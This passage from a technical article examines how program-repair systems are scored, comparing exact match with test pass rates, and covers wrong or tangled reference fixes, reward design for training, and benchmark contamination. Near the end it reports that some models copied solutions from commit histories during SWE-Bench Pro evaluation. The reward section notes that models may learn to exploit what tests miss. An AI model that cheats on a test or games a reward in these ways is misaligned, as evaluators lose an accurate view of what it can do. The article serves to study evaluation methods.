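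Getafix deliberately looks for the canonical fix. It gives each candidate a score:

```
score = prevalence × location × specialisation
```

Prevalence is the share of past fixes that used the pattern. Location is how often developers applied the pattern at that distance from the warning. Specialisation is higher for patterns that fit fewer places in the code. In an example with invented numbers, Bader and colleagues give a general early-return pattern a score of 0.03 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.3. A version that also requires the faulty call to follow gets 0.02 × 0.9 × 200 = 3.6. The rarer pattern scores higher because it fits the code much more closely.

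In use, developers accepted suggestions far more often than the 12% match rate would predict. Facebook reran the analyser on the top suggestion and showed it only if the warning had gone, which happened 84% of the time. Over three months, developers dealt with about 250 null-dereference warnings that came with a suggestion. They accepted it in 42% of cases and wrote an equivalent fix themselves in another 9%. If suggestions that failed the analyser are counted as rejected, the acceptance rate falls to about 35%, still roughly three times the match rate. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different warnings, and the deployed version left out patterns that add assertions or only remove code.

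### How often correct fixes differ from the reference

*How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* compared 177 correct patches from ten older Java repair tools with the developers' fixes. Of these, 132 were identical and 45 (25.4%) were not. Most of the 45 changed the same place in a different way. For one bug, the developer deleted an `if` statement, while the tool kept it and added a condition that could never be true. The two programs behave identically, but the tool's version leaves code that never runs and will confuse the next reader.

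A quarter is probably too low for modern systems. The older tools could make only a limited range of edits, and the study counted a patch as correct only if it was equivalent to the developer's. The bugs were also small. The developer's fix averaged 2.3 lines when a tool wrote an identical patch and 5.7 lines when the tool's patch differed in both place and content.

Language models differ from the reference more often. *FixEval* (Haque, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) collected programs submitted to programming competitions and paired each rejected program with the same person's later accepted one, which served as the reference fix. Each test problem had about 25 test cases. The table shows results for CodeT5, an early language model for code. In some runs it also received the judge's verdict on the faulty program, such as "time limit exceeded".

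| Language | Verdict given? | Exact match | Pass rate, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | no | 2.96% | 8.65% |
| Java | yes | 2.45% | 10.94% |
| Python | no | 2.74% | 6.86% |
| Python | yes | 2.97% | 7.32% |

These figures suggest that roughly 60% to 80% of the passing programs differed from the reference. This is an estimate because Haque and colleagues computed the match rate on the whole test set but the pass rate on a sample of two programs per problem. The verdict seems to have helped the Java model pass more tests while slightly lowering its match rate. Anyone who looked only at exact match would have concluded that the verdict was useless or harmful. But the Java pass rates come from fewer than 600 programs, so the improvement could be partly luck.

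On harder repairs the match rate can be zero. *AgenticRepair* (2026) describes a system that fixed 220 of 300 security vulnerabilities according to the benchmark's check. It submitted 298 patches, and none was identical to the reference fix. The study also measured how many changed lines each patch shared with the reference:

```
similarity = lines changed in both patches / lines changed in either patch
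```

The average was 0.12, and *AgenticRepair* concludes that the system writes alternative repairs instead of reproducing the reference. That is likely true of many of its patches, but the measure can't establish it. Applied to the file server, where the reference fix adds one line that calls `path.basename`, the measure gives:

| Patch | Similarity | Is the server safe? |
|---|---|---|
| The reference line, added one line too late | 1 | no |
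| (b) the same fix with a new variable name | 0 | yes |
| (c) path check | 0 | yes |
| (d) upload line deleted | 0 | yes, but uploads no longer work |

Patch (b) does exactly what the reference fix does but gets the same score as the patch that breaks uploads. The only patch that leaves the vulnerability in place gets the maximum score of 1.

Successful patches for the same issue tend to differ less in where they change the code than in how they change it. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 350 SWE-bench issues that at least two models had resolved, and in 93.7% of them, all the successful models changed exactly the same functions. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) collected patches from many models and agents for 619 tasks and, after removing near-duplicates, still had an average of about 45 passing patches per task. Some of these patches may be wrong, since they only had to pass the official tests.

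Models also agree with each other fairly often. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compared patches from several companies' leading models. The most similar pair, GPT and DeepSeek, wrote identical patches for 36% of the SWE-bench issues that both resolved. So models may share a canonical fix that isn't always the one the developer chose, and exact match doesn't count that agreement.

### How many of the creative patches are right

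For the 200 compilation errors in ComBench, Li and colleagues judged by hand which patches preserved the developer's intent. Subtracting the matches, under their looser definition, from the patches that compiled and from those judged correct shows what happened to the rest:

| Model | Compiles | Judged correct | Matches | Compiles without matching | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 146 | 82 | 40 | 106 | 42 (40%) |
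| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 73 | 48 | 68 | 25 (37%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 114 | 68 | 41 | 73 | 27 (37%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent | 131 | 84 | 52 | 79 | 32 (41%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 81 | 40 | 26 | 55 | 14 (25%) |

The last column assumes that every match was correct, which is very nearly true in these data. Across the models tested, 25% to 41% of the non-matching patches that compiled were correct. Compiling is a weak check, so the share should be higher among patches that have also passed good tests. Still, the table shows that a single model's creative patches can include dozens of correct fixes and a larger number of incorrect ones.

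Neither exact match nor compile rate ranks the models reliably. Exact match misleadingly puts Gemini ahead of GPT-5. Compared with Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent, GPT-5 produced 15 more patches that compiled but two fewer that were correct.

The creative patches ranged from harmless to misleading. One error was a conditional expression with its last part missing, `a ? b`. A model could turn it into `a && b`, while the agent wrote `a ? b : false`. The two fixes give the same result when `a` and `b` are booleans. In OpenSSL, a cryptography library, the code used an error name that didn't exist. GPT-5 replaced it with a generic error name from nearby code. The patched code compiled, but it sent a misleading alert to the other side of the connection. The developer's fix reported a bad key instead.

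### When the ranking reverses

Berabi and colleagues' 2024 results show the same kind of disagreement. The models are long out of date, but the pattern is unusually clear. The table covers security alerts that depend on data flow, with one attempt per issue. "Long context" means the alert with 50 lines on either side.

| Model and input | Pass rate | Exact match | Matches as a share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
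| GPT-4, shortened code, two examples | 74.74% | 3.18% | 4% |
| GPT-4, shortened code, no examples | 64.71% | 1.84% | 3% |
| GPT-4, long context, two examples | 51.62% | 6.58% | 13% |
| GPT-4, whole file, no examples | 50.12% | 0.85% | 2% |
| StarCoder, fine-tuned, shortened code | 49.15% | 10.63% | 22% |

With shortened code and two examples, GPT-4's fixes pass the analyser about 1.5 times as often as those of StarCoder, a smaller open model. But StarCoder's fixes match the developer's more than three times as often as GPT-4's. This is probably because Berabi and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder on about 3,500 human fixes, which showed how developers usually repair each type of issue, while GPT-4 had only the two examples in its prompt.

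Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, though. Without it, GPT-4 produced exact matches twice as often with long context as with shortened code, although its pass rate was 23 points lower. GPT-3.5 shows the same reversal. Its pass rate was 51.71% on shortened code and 17.17% with long context, while its exact match rate was 2.47% and 5.50%. Perhaps the extra lines show the models how the project names things and which helper functions it already uses. Shortening the code would remove these hints along with the distractions.

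Which of the two models wrote more correct fixes? The scores can't settle this, but they do show what the answer depends on. Suppose that all matches are correct, that the analyser rejects no correct fix, and that a share s of each model's other passing patches is correct. Then the true rates are

```
GPT-4:      3.18 + 71.56 s
StarCoder: 10.63 + 38.52 s
```

GPT-4 is better than StarCoder when s is above about 23%, and worse when it is below. The share was higher than 23% for every model on ComBench, so GPT-4 was probably better if the two models' creative patches were equally good, but they may not have been. If all of StarCoder's passing patches were correct, GPT-4 would need about 64% of its non-matching ones to be correct to equal it.

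### Whether the trade-off is necessary

The definitions allow a system to score well on both functional correctness and exact match. If every reference fix passes the check, a system that always reproduced the reference would score 100% on both. Writing more correct fixes should also raise both scores, as long as some of the additional fixes take the usual form.

Berabi and colleagues' own method does this for StarCoder. The table compares the model trained on long context with the one trained on shortened code, again giving each model one attempt.

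| Category of alert | Pass, long context | Pass, short code before merging | Pass, after merging | Match, long context | Match, after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax, such as missing tags | 17.74% | 78.97% | 70.05% | 16.93% | 41.19% |
| Wrong values and unreleased resources | 28.90% | 81.60% | 82.75% | 18.35% | 34.23% |
| Mismatches between functions | 20.02% | 87.62% | 77.38% | 11.01% | 44.59% |
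| Security, misused functions and settings | 22.24% | 79.20% | 74.68% | 8.14% | 20.18% |
| Security, data flow | 5.19% | 52.40% | 49.15% | 7.14% | 10.63% |

Shortening the code raised both rates in all five categories. Both rates also rose in every category for GPT-4 without examples when it received shortened code instead of the whole file. The last row includes an odd case where the exact-match rate is higher than the pass rate.

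For GPT-4 with two examples, shortened code gave a higher pass rate than long context in every category, but exact match rose in only two of the five. It was almost unchanged for syntax alerts and fell for the other two categories, from 44.05% to 37.05% for wrong values and unreleased resources, and from 6.58% to 3.18% for data flow. Berabi and colleagues' claim that their approach beats the baselines by a considerable margin on both metrics is therefore too strong for this model.

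The trade-off seems to appear in some comparisons but not others. StarCoder performed so poorly with long context that better input could improve both metrics. GPT-4 already passed most checks, so changing its input could affect the form of its fixes more than how many passed. If one metric rises and the other falls after a particular change, that doesn't show that every improvement involves the same trade-off.

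### What happens when patches are merged

Merging the short patch into the full file lowered StarCoder's pass rate by between 3 and 10 points in four of the five categories and raised it by about one point in the other. Exact match stayed the same in four categories and fell by 0.06 points in one. Berabi and colleagues explain that some of the more "creative" fixes can't be integrated into the original file.

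This could happen on the file server. Patch (c) declares a constant, `root`. The original function might also have declared `root`, on a line that the shortening step deleted. The model's input would not have included that line, so its patch would work in the short version. After merging, the function would declare `root` twice and the JavaScript would not run. The reference fix declares nothing new and would merge without trouble.

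The stable match rate is weaker evidence for canonical fixes than it looks. Berabi and colleagues built their clean reference fixes by applying the changes from the short version to the original file, just as the merging step does. Merging a short patch that matches the short reference should therefore produce the full reference almost automatically. The result shows that creative patches carry some extra risk in this system, which a better merging step could reduce.

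### What canonical and creative fixes are good for

Canonical fixes save reviewers time because a developer who has seen the same change many times can check it quickly. This is why Bader and colleagues wanted suggestions to look like human ones. Creative patches can take much longer to read. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found that patches from SWE-Agent, a widely used agent, were often needlessly complex and longer than the developers' fixes, and that they touched more files. METR's study of maintainers showed that projects can reject a working patch because of its code quality.

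A project's conventions can also affect whether a fix works. One ComBench error came from Bitcoin's code, where the compiler reported that `std::span` didn't exist. GPT-5 added the standard header file that defines it, which is the canonical fix for C++ in general. But Bitcoin had its own version of `span`, and the developer had included that instead. Li and colleagues judged GPT-5's patch incorrect because it didn't fit the project's data structures and could break other builds.

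A fix that looks familiar can also be wrong. Bader and colleagues warn that Getafix may insert an early return because similar code had one, even where the rest of the function must run. Such a patch removes the warning and looks normal, so a busy reviewer might approve it more readily than an odd-looking patch that works.

Creative fixes can be better than the reference. Patch (c) keeps users' subfolders, while the developer's line discards them. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* found that correct fixes for the same issue can also differ in speed, and the developer's isn't necessarily the fastest. A team that insisted on matches would miss these improvements. But patch (d) is creative too, and a low match rate doesn't show whether a system mostly writes fixes like (c) or like (d).

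### Rewarding similarity or passing tests

The choice of metric matters even more when it is used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. A reward based on tests requires a working copy of each project, while one based on similarity requires only the developer's fix.

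Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, used similarity to train Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, on past bug fixes from GitHub. The reward was:

```
−1                                   if the output has the wrong format
similarity(patch, reference fix)     otherwise, from 0 to 1
```

A standard Python function computes the similarity from the text of the two patches. Comparing patches instead of whole programs matters because rewarding whole-program similarity would teach a model to leave the code unchanged. In *FixEval*, returning the faulty Java program unchanged scored 80 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of text overlap, while CodeT5's attempted repairs scored about 62. When patches are compared, a model gains nothing by making no changes, since an empty patch has no text in common with the reference fix.

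To compare repair ability alone, Wei and colleagues gave each model the right files and let it write one patch per issue in SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Correct format | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.3 | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Trained to imitate worked examples | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Trained with the similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement over the original model came from learning the output format. But the model trained with the similarity reward also scored five points higher than the model trained on worked examples, which had learned the format too. So a reward that never runs any code can improve a model's results on tests.

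Although the model was trained using similarity, the full system ran tests to select its patches. It wrote 500 patches for each issue, chose one using existing tests and tests the model had generated, and resolved 41.0% of the issues. With 20 patches per issue, it resolved 33.6%.

Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for any other well-formed patch. The average reward was still close to zero at the end of training, and the model's repairs improved less. The training method explains why. It compares the attempts at each issue with one another:

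```
advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

Each group had 16 attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of an exact match on each attempt, there is about an 85% chance that all 16 miss. If they all have the right format, they receive the same reward of 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. A similarity score nearly always differs between attempts, so the model can learn something from nearly every issue.

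The model may still learn the wrong thing. On the file server, the misplaced `path.basename` line would earn a higher reward than patch (c), which is secure. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage a model from exploring equivalent solutions written differently.

Later experiments found other weaknesses in text similarity. *Satori-SWE* (2025) reports that a string-matching reward reduced syntax errors but did not improve the model's reasoning. A reward from a second model, trained to judge patches, significantly improved performance but led to more syntax errors. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared text similarity with a language model's estimate of whether two patches have the same meaning, and the estimate worked better. Text similarity scores were unreliable below 0.5, whereas the model's estimates remained useful even when the code looked quite different, as one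 would expect if many good attempts are creative.

Other developers have trained models by running code. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes two examples. DeepSWE, a coding agent unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, was rewarded only when a check confirmed that it had completed the task, and its results were among the best for open models at the time. Qwen3-Coder trained in 20,000 parallel environments, which suggests how much equipment this approach can require. The survey doesn't compare either system with a version trained on similarity, so their success can't be credited to the reward alone.

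A reward for passing tests gives creative and canonical fixes the same credit, but it also gives full credit to wrong fixes that pass. A reward for similarity to the developer's fix gives no special credit for deleting a feature to silence an analyser, since the developer rarely did that, but it does reward wrong fixes that closely resemble the developer's. Model developers can combine the two, for example by using similarity for projects that won't run and tests for those that will.

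A model rewarded for similarity to developers' fixes learns their style, so it will probably have a higher exact-match rate than an equally capable model rewarded for passing tests. The model rewarded for passing tests will probably have the higher pass rate, partly because it has learned what the tests miss. An evaluator comparing the two should be most sceptical of each model's score on the metric closest to its training reward.

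## Reference fixes that are wrong, mixed with other changes or memorised

The exact-match rate is a lower bound on the share of correct fixes because a copy of a correct fix is also correct, but this reasoning fails if the developer's fix was wrong. The rate also doesn't show whether a system worked out the matching fix or had seen it in training, though the patch is equally good either way.

### Developers' fixes that were wrong

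Developers quite often get a fix wrong. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs in released versions of Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. The share was 39% for concurrency bugs, which involve parts of a program that run at the same time. For 27% of the incorrect fixes, the developer had never worked on the relevant files before.

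Gu, Barr and colleagues report in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?* that bad fixes made up as much as 9% of all bugs in three Java projects. This figure is lower, but it is a share of bugs rather than of fixes, so the two results don't conflict.

Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, examined public records of 25,113 security vulnerabilities with open-source patches and found that 1,646 had more than one patch. Often this was only because the developers had to repair several versions of the program, but in 641 cases an earlier patch was incomplete, and in 119 a patch introduced a new bug. Together these cases make up about 3% of the vulnerabilities. The true share is probably higher, because a bad fix is counted only if somebody noticed it and added the later patch to the record.

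One of the incomplete fixes was in XFS, a Linux file system. The program read a number from the disk and used it to decide how much memory to reserve, so a very large number could cause an overflow. The first patch added a limit:

```
int count;
count = be32_to_cpu(...);            // read the number from the disk
if (count > XFS_ACL_MAX_ENTRIES)     // added by the first patch
    return ERR_PTR(-EFSCORRUPTED);
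```

`count` is an `int`, which can be negative, so the largest numbers on the disk become negative when the program stores them in it. For example, 4,294,967,295 becomes −1, which passes the check because it is below the limit. The developers fixed this 18 days later by declaring `count` as `unsigned int`. If a benchmark used the first patch as its reference fix, exact match would mark that patch correct, although it leaves the vulnerability in place, and mark the complete fix wrong.

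Some bad fixes go unnoticed for much longer. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages, reran known attacks on the versions that security advisories list as patched. The attack still worked for 94 advisories. Some of these advisories may name the wrong version, but two packages, each with at least half a million downloads a week, were still vulnerable in their latest release.

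A dataset can also contain the wrong commit. In 127 of the records that Qi, Li and Wang examined, the links included both the commit that introduced the vulnerability and the one that fixed it, and the database has no separate label for commits that introduce vulnerabilities. An evaluator who automatically collects reference fixes from such links could end up with the commit that caused the vulnerability.

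So any large, unchecked collection of reference fixes will include some for which P1, the premise that every matching patch is correct, is false. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that a human-written patch still needs separate evidence that it is correct. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had previously merged, though they could reject working code for its style.

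The exact-match rate can still be a lower bound on the true fix rate when a fair number of references are wrong, because it is too high only if wrong matches outnumber correct fixes that don't match. With five attempts, Berabi and colleagues' best system matched the reference fix for 20.3% of data-flow security alerts. If 24.4% of those references were wrong, the top of Yin and colleagues' range, about 5 of the 20.3 points would be wrong matches. For another 61.4% of alerts, some patch passed the analyser but none matched the reference. If the system had a correct patch for more than about 8% of those alerts, the exact-match rate would still be below the true rate.

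### Fixes mixed with other changes

Developers often make other changes in the same commit as a fix. Researchers call such a commit tangled. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, measured how common this is in 28 Java projects. They recruited researchers to label all 289,904 lines that developers had changed while fixing 2,328 bugs. Four people labelled each line, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

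| Kind of change | Share of all changed lines | Share in production code |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the bug fix | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| Tests | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Documentation and comments | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Whitespace | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Refactoring | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Unrelated improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Not part of the fix, but the labellers disagreed on the kind | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| Labellers disagreed on whether it was part of the fix | 8.9% | 14.3% |

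Only a quarter of the changed lines belonged to the fix, but most of the rest would have little effect on an exact-match score, because an evaluator can leave out test files and ignore comments and whitespace. Refactoring and unrelated improvements are harder to remove. Herbold and colleagues estimate that they affect between 12% and 35% of bugs, depending on how one counts the disputed lines. If the same share applied to a repair benchmark built from raw commits, a system that made only the necessary changes could match at most 65% to 88% of the reference fixes.

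Comparing the exact text would lower the limit further, because about half of the commits also changed comments in production code.

In the file server example, a patch with only the `path.basename` line can't match the developer's whole commit, which also makes an unrelated change from `doBBB()` to `doXYZ()`. That change makes a match nearly impossible, but a patch that did match would still fix the vulnerability.

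Suppose a system reproduces the developer's fix exactly for 20 of 100 issues, but a quarter of the commits also contain unrelated changes. If those commits are spread evenly, exact matches fall from 20 to 15. The number of correct fixes stays the same, so the exact-match rate is still a lower bound on the rate of correct fixes, but a looser one.

### When an evaluator splits a commit

Tangling distorts the results more if an evaluator treats each changed function as a separate fix. The file server commit then produces two test items, `uploadFile` and `doUnrelated`. A system that changes `doBBB()` to `doXYZ()` gets an exact match on the second, although that change has nothing to do with the vulnerability.

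Audits of vulnerability detection datasets suggest that such items are common. These datasets usually label a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it. The audits check only this label, not whether the fix was correct, but a function that never had the flaw can't provide a useful reference fix for it.

In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) checked all 35,849 functions labelled "vulnerable" in three widely used datasets, BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. AI agents rebuilt the old and the fixed version of each program, then looked for an input that triggered the flaw in the old version and ran it on both. The agents confirmed 57.2% of the labels and corrected 19.0%. Another 22.3% remained undecided and 1.5% couldn't be tested, so between 19% and 43% of the labels were wrong if the agents' decisions were right. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the decisions without knowing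 the agents' conclusions, and agreed with at least 90% of both the confirmations and the corrections.

Smaller manual audits often found more errors, but their results depend on what counts as an error. *DiverseVul* (2023) judged 25% of BigVul's labels correct, while *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) put the figure at 54%. Zhang and Chen cite a third audit, *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), which found 39 vulnerable functions among 100. Much of the disagreement concerns flaws that involve several functions. *DiverseVul* counts a label as wrong if a reader couldn't recognise the flaw from that function alone. This is stricter than necessary for repair, since a correct fix may well have to change such a function.

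The share of functions unrelated to the vulnerability is more relevant to repair. *DiverseVul* puts it at 17.4% to 50% across four datasets. Some of these functions had only spacing changes.

Checking labels by hand helps, but people have to check whether each function is vulnerable. According to *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), 94% of the vulnerable labels were correct in SVEN, a dataset labelled by hand, but only 24% were correct in data taken from Devign. People had checked Devign by hand too, but only for whether each commit was related to security.

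### How Berabi and colleagues cleaned their reference fixes

Berabi and colleagues started with the 500,000 most-starred GitHub projects. They left out commits that merged branches or renamed files, and searched the rest for pairs of file versions in which an alert had disappeared.

Their audit of 50 pairs from each category suggests that only about 100,000 of the 380,000 pairs, or 26%, contained a good fix, if the shares in the samples held for all the pairs. P1 would then be false for most of the dataset if the pairs were used as reference fixes. Developers had often just deleted the code, so a system tested on those pairs could get an exact match by deleting a feature.

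People therefore labelled the candidates by hand and kept only those in which the change properly fixed the alert. An automatic step then removed unrelated edits:

1. It shortened the original file to the lines that the analyser needed to report the alert.
2. It kept an edit from the developer's commit only if the edited line was in the short version or next to a line that was.
3. It checked that the resulting short fix parsed and that the alert was gone.
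4. It applied the remaining edits to the full original file, which gave the reference fix.

In the file server, the shortening step deletes the function that calls `doBBB()`, so the change to `doXYZ()` disappears. The `path.basename` line stays because it is next to the line that builds `dest`.

The manual labelling and the automatic trimming both make the lower bound better than one based on raw commits. Labelling removes bad references, so a match is much more likely to be correct. Trimming removes edits that no repair system could predict, so more correct patches can match and the bound is closer to the true rate.

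The cleaning could still have introduced or missed some errors. People approved the developer's change before the automatic step trimmed it, so they didn't necessarily see the final reference fix. For example, if a fix calls a new function defined much further down the file, trimming might keep the call and drop the definition. The result would parse, and the analyser might accept it, but the program would crash. Herbold and colleagues found a similar problem with a tool that detects refactoring automatically. Of the lines it marked as refactoring, 21.6% were part of the bug fix.

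Labellers can also miss a subtle mistake. The XFS patch looks like a sensible fix, and the developers who wrote and merged it knew the code far better than an outside labeller would.

### Reference fixes that models remember

Most benchmarks take their bugs from public projects, so the fixes are public too. If a model was trained on those fixes, researchers call the benchmark contaminated for that model. Contamination differs from overfitting to a test suite because a memorised patch can be correct.

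OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that its staff considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these problems required a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

For the analysis it published in February 2026, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the problem's identifier, its description, the reference fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the problem each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away the answer, and people reviewed the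 examples that OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced details of some problems or their fixes, but the published examples aren't equally strong evidence:

- Gemini received only a problem's identifier, and answered with the new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change.
- Claude quoted four lines of code and the comment above them, word for word. The reference fix deletes these lines, so they were already in the public project before the fix. Claude could have quoted them from the old version of the file, although it also knew that the fix removed or changed them.
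- GPT-5.2 received an identifier and part of a sentence, and wrote down the right new condition for Django's login function but put it in the wrong place.

OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact reference fix. However, the order of the lines is different:

```
# reference fix
if username is None:
    username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)
if username is None or password is None:
    return

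# GPT-5.2's version
if username is None or password is None:
    return
if username is None:
    username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)
```

Some websites identify users by e-mail address. On those sites `username` can be empty at first, and the line with `kwargs.get` fills it in. GPT-5.2's version returns before reaching that line, so these users couldn't log in. The version is wrong, and it would also fail a strict exact-match check. But GPT-5.2 called it approximate and didn't have the file, so it might have put the condition in the right place during a real repair.

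OpenAI didn't report how many problems each model had memorised, but Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate this for other models in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They gave each model the issue descriptions piece by piece, without the code, and had people check whether its replies contained details it hadn't been given. Every model recalled some detail, such as the name of the right file, for more than 65% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and parts of the actual patch or the tests for more than 18%.

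### What memory does to the scores

A memorised copy of a correct reference fix is still a correct fix, so the exact-match rate remains a lower bound on the share of the benchmark's issues that the system fixed correctly. But it may not be a lower bound for new issues. Suppose a model matches the reference fix for 25 of 100 issues, but had memorised 15 of those fixes. It matched only 10 of the other 85, or about 12%. A company that wants to use the model on its own private code should expect a match rate closer to 12% than 25%.

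Memorisation can also raise the pass rate. Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified by rewording the descriptions, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting some of it without changing its behaviour. In Django, `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Pass rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same disguise didn't lower the pass rate on issues newer than the models, so it probably hadn't just made the problems harder. The drop doesn't measure recall of fixes alone, because familiarity with Django's code helps a model even if it was never trained on the fix.

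Exact match can help to detect memorisation. A match on a one-line fix is weak evidence of it, since many fixes of that length have an obvious form. But a long fix can usually be written in many ways, so frequent matches on long fixes would suggest that the model had seen them. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared passing patches with the reference fixes for its own tasks and found no sign of verbatim recall, though it notes that this doesn't rule out contamination.

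*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) suggests a different test, in which a model gets the same problem in several separate sessions. A memorised fix should be the same each time, while fixes produced by reasoning should vary somewhat. The test would wrongly flag as memorised any fix with only one natural form, such as replacing `new Integer(key)` with `Integer.valueOf(key)`. The paper also cites an earlier finding that for about a third of successful patches on SWE-bench, the solution was already in the issue or its comments. A system could match such a fix by copying it, without having memorised anything.

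### Whether a licence keeps test data out of training

Berabi and colleagues used software licences to guard against memorisation. They trained on projects with permissive licences, which let others reuse the code with few conditions, and built their test set of 1,818 examples from projects with restrictive licences. No project appears in both sets, which prevents leakage from their own training data. They also argue that it is reasonable to assume the makers of the underlying models hadn't trained on the restricted code, since nobody was supposed to.

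This argument is strong for StarCoder, whose makers trained it only on permissively licensed code, but it is an assumption for GPT-4, whose training data OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Verbatim recall can't have mattered much to GPT-4's results on data-flow security alerts, because with shortened code and two examples, its first attempt matched the reference fix for only 3.2% of them. GPT-4 could still have remembered the general approach of some fixes and written them differently.

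In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea. They took the benchmark's public problems only from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They expected this to keep the code out of commercial training sets. When OpenAI ran its memory test on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model produced a complete reference fix word for word. The licences may have helped, although they didn't keep everything out. The difference may also be because the problems are newer and their fixes much longer, at 107 lines on average.

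Deng and colleagues also bought private code from start-ups to make a separate set of problems. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public problems but 9.1% of the private ones, and GPT-5 solved 41.8% and 15.7%. The models can't have memorised private code they never had access to, but the private projects may also be harder, so we can't tell from the gap how much memorisation contributed.

A licence-based split like that of Berabi and colleagues would probably not be enough today, because it depends on model developers avoiding restricted code, which outsiders usually can't verify. Berabi and colleagues also chose popular projects, while *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark for code review, avoids them because model developers are more likely to have collected their code. It also favours copyleft projects, but still recommends testing a model only on changes merged after the model's training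 data ends.

Even recent projects can contain old code. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested three models on projects created after the models' training data was supposed to end, and about 15% of the projects showed signs of memorisation. Some of these may be false alarms, since the statistical test would flag about 5% of projects by chance. But one project flagged for all three models was a collection of Java teaching projects, and similar material had been on GitHub since 2018.

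A licence also can't stop an agent from looking up the answer during the test. According to The Decoder, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

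## Measures that narrow the gap between the two metrics

An evaluator can narrow the gap by loosening the exact-match criterion, which accepts more correct patches and raises the lower bound, or by making the functional check stricter, which rejects more wrong patches and lowers the upper bound. Either change can introduce new errors. A person or a language model can also judge the patches, which gives an estimate of the true success rate instead of a bound.

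### Comparing syntax trees and compiled code

The mildest way to loosen exact match is to ignore whitespace and comments. Comparing syntax trees also ignores punctuation that doesn't affect the structure of the code, such as redundant brackets. Comparing compiled code ignores even more, including the names of local variables. Researchers call two versions of a program trivially compiler-equivalent if they compile to the same instructions.

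The table compares several patches for the file server with the reference fix. The last column is for a hypothetical version of the server written in Java.

| Patch | Same tokens | Same syntax tree | Same compiled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference line with a comment above it | yes | yes | yes |
| The reference line with extra brackets around the call | no | yes, in most JavaScript parsers | yes |
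| The reference line, with `fileName` renamed to `name` throughout | no | no | yes |
| (b) the cleaned name goes into a new variable | no | no | depends on the compiler |
| (c) path check | no | no | no |

A syntax tree includes names, whereas compiled Java code refers to local variables by number. Patch (b) has one more variable than the reference fix, and Java's standard compiler keeps it, so the compiled instructions differ. A heavily optimising compiler would probably produce the same code for both.

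Real fixes differ in similar ways. *SoK* describes a vulnerability in binutils, a set of tools for compiled programs. The developers' fix raises an error if `bytes > sizeof(val)`, while a repair system wrote the condition as `!(bytes <= 8)`. The two conditions have different syntax trees, but `val` takes up 8 bytes, so an optimising compiler should reduce them to the same comparison.

Comparing compiled code is a safe way to loosen exact match, because identical instructions behave identically. Replacing names with numbers is riskier. If an evaluator also numbers the functions that a patch calls, `path.dirname(fileName)` looks the same as `path.basename(fileName)`. But `dirname` removes only the last part of a path, so an attacker could overwrite the server's code by uploading a file called `../server.js/x`.

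Comparing syntax trees adds little to exact match. In Cai and Jiang's experiments, it raised the match rate by 0 to about 2 percentage points. For the best model on Python bugs, the rate rose from 18.0% to 18.9%.

Compiled code can add much more. Ouyang, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Benchmarking Automated Program Repair*, ran 12 repair tools on 140 Java bugs from Defects4J that each needed a one-line change. They told the tools where each bug was and let most of them write up to 100 patches per bug. Two of the researchers then read every patch that passed the tests and called it genuine if it was equivalent to the developer's fix.

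The table adds up the bugs for which each tool had at least one patch of the given kind. It leaves out PraPR, which edits compiled code and so has no source code to compare.

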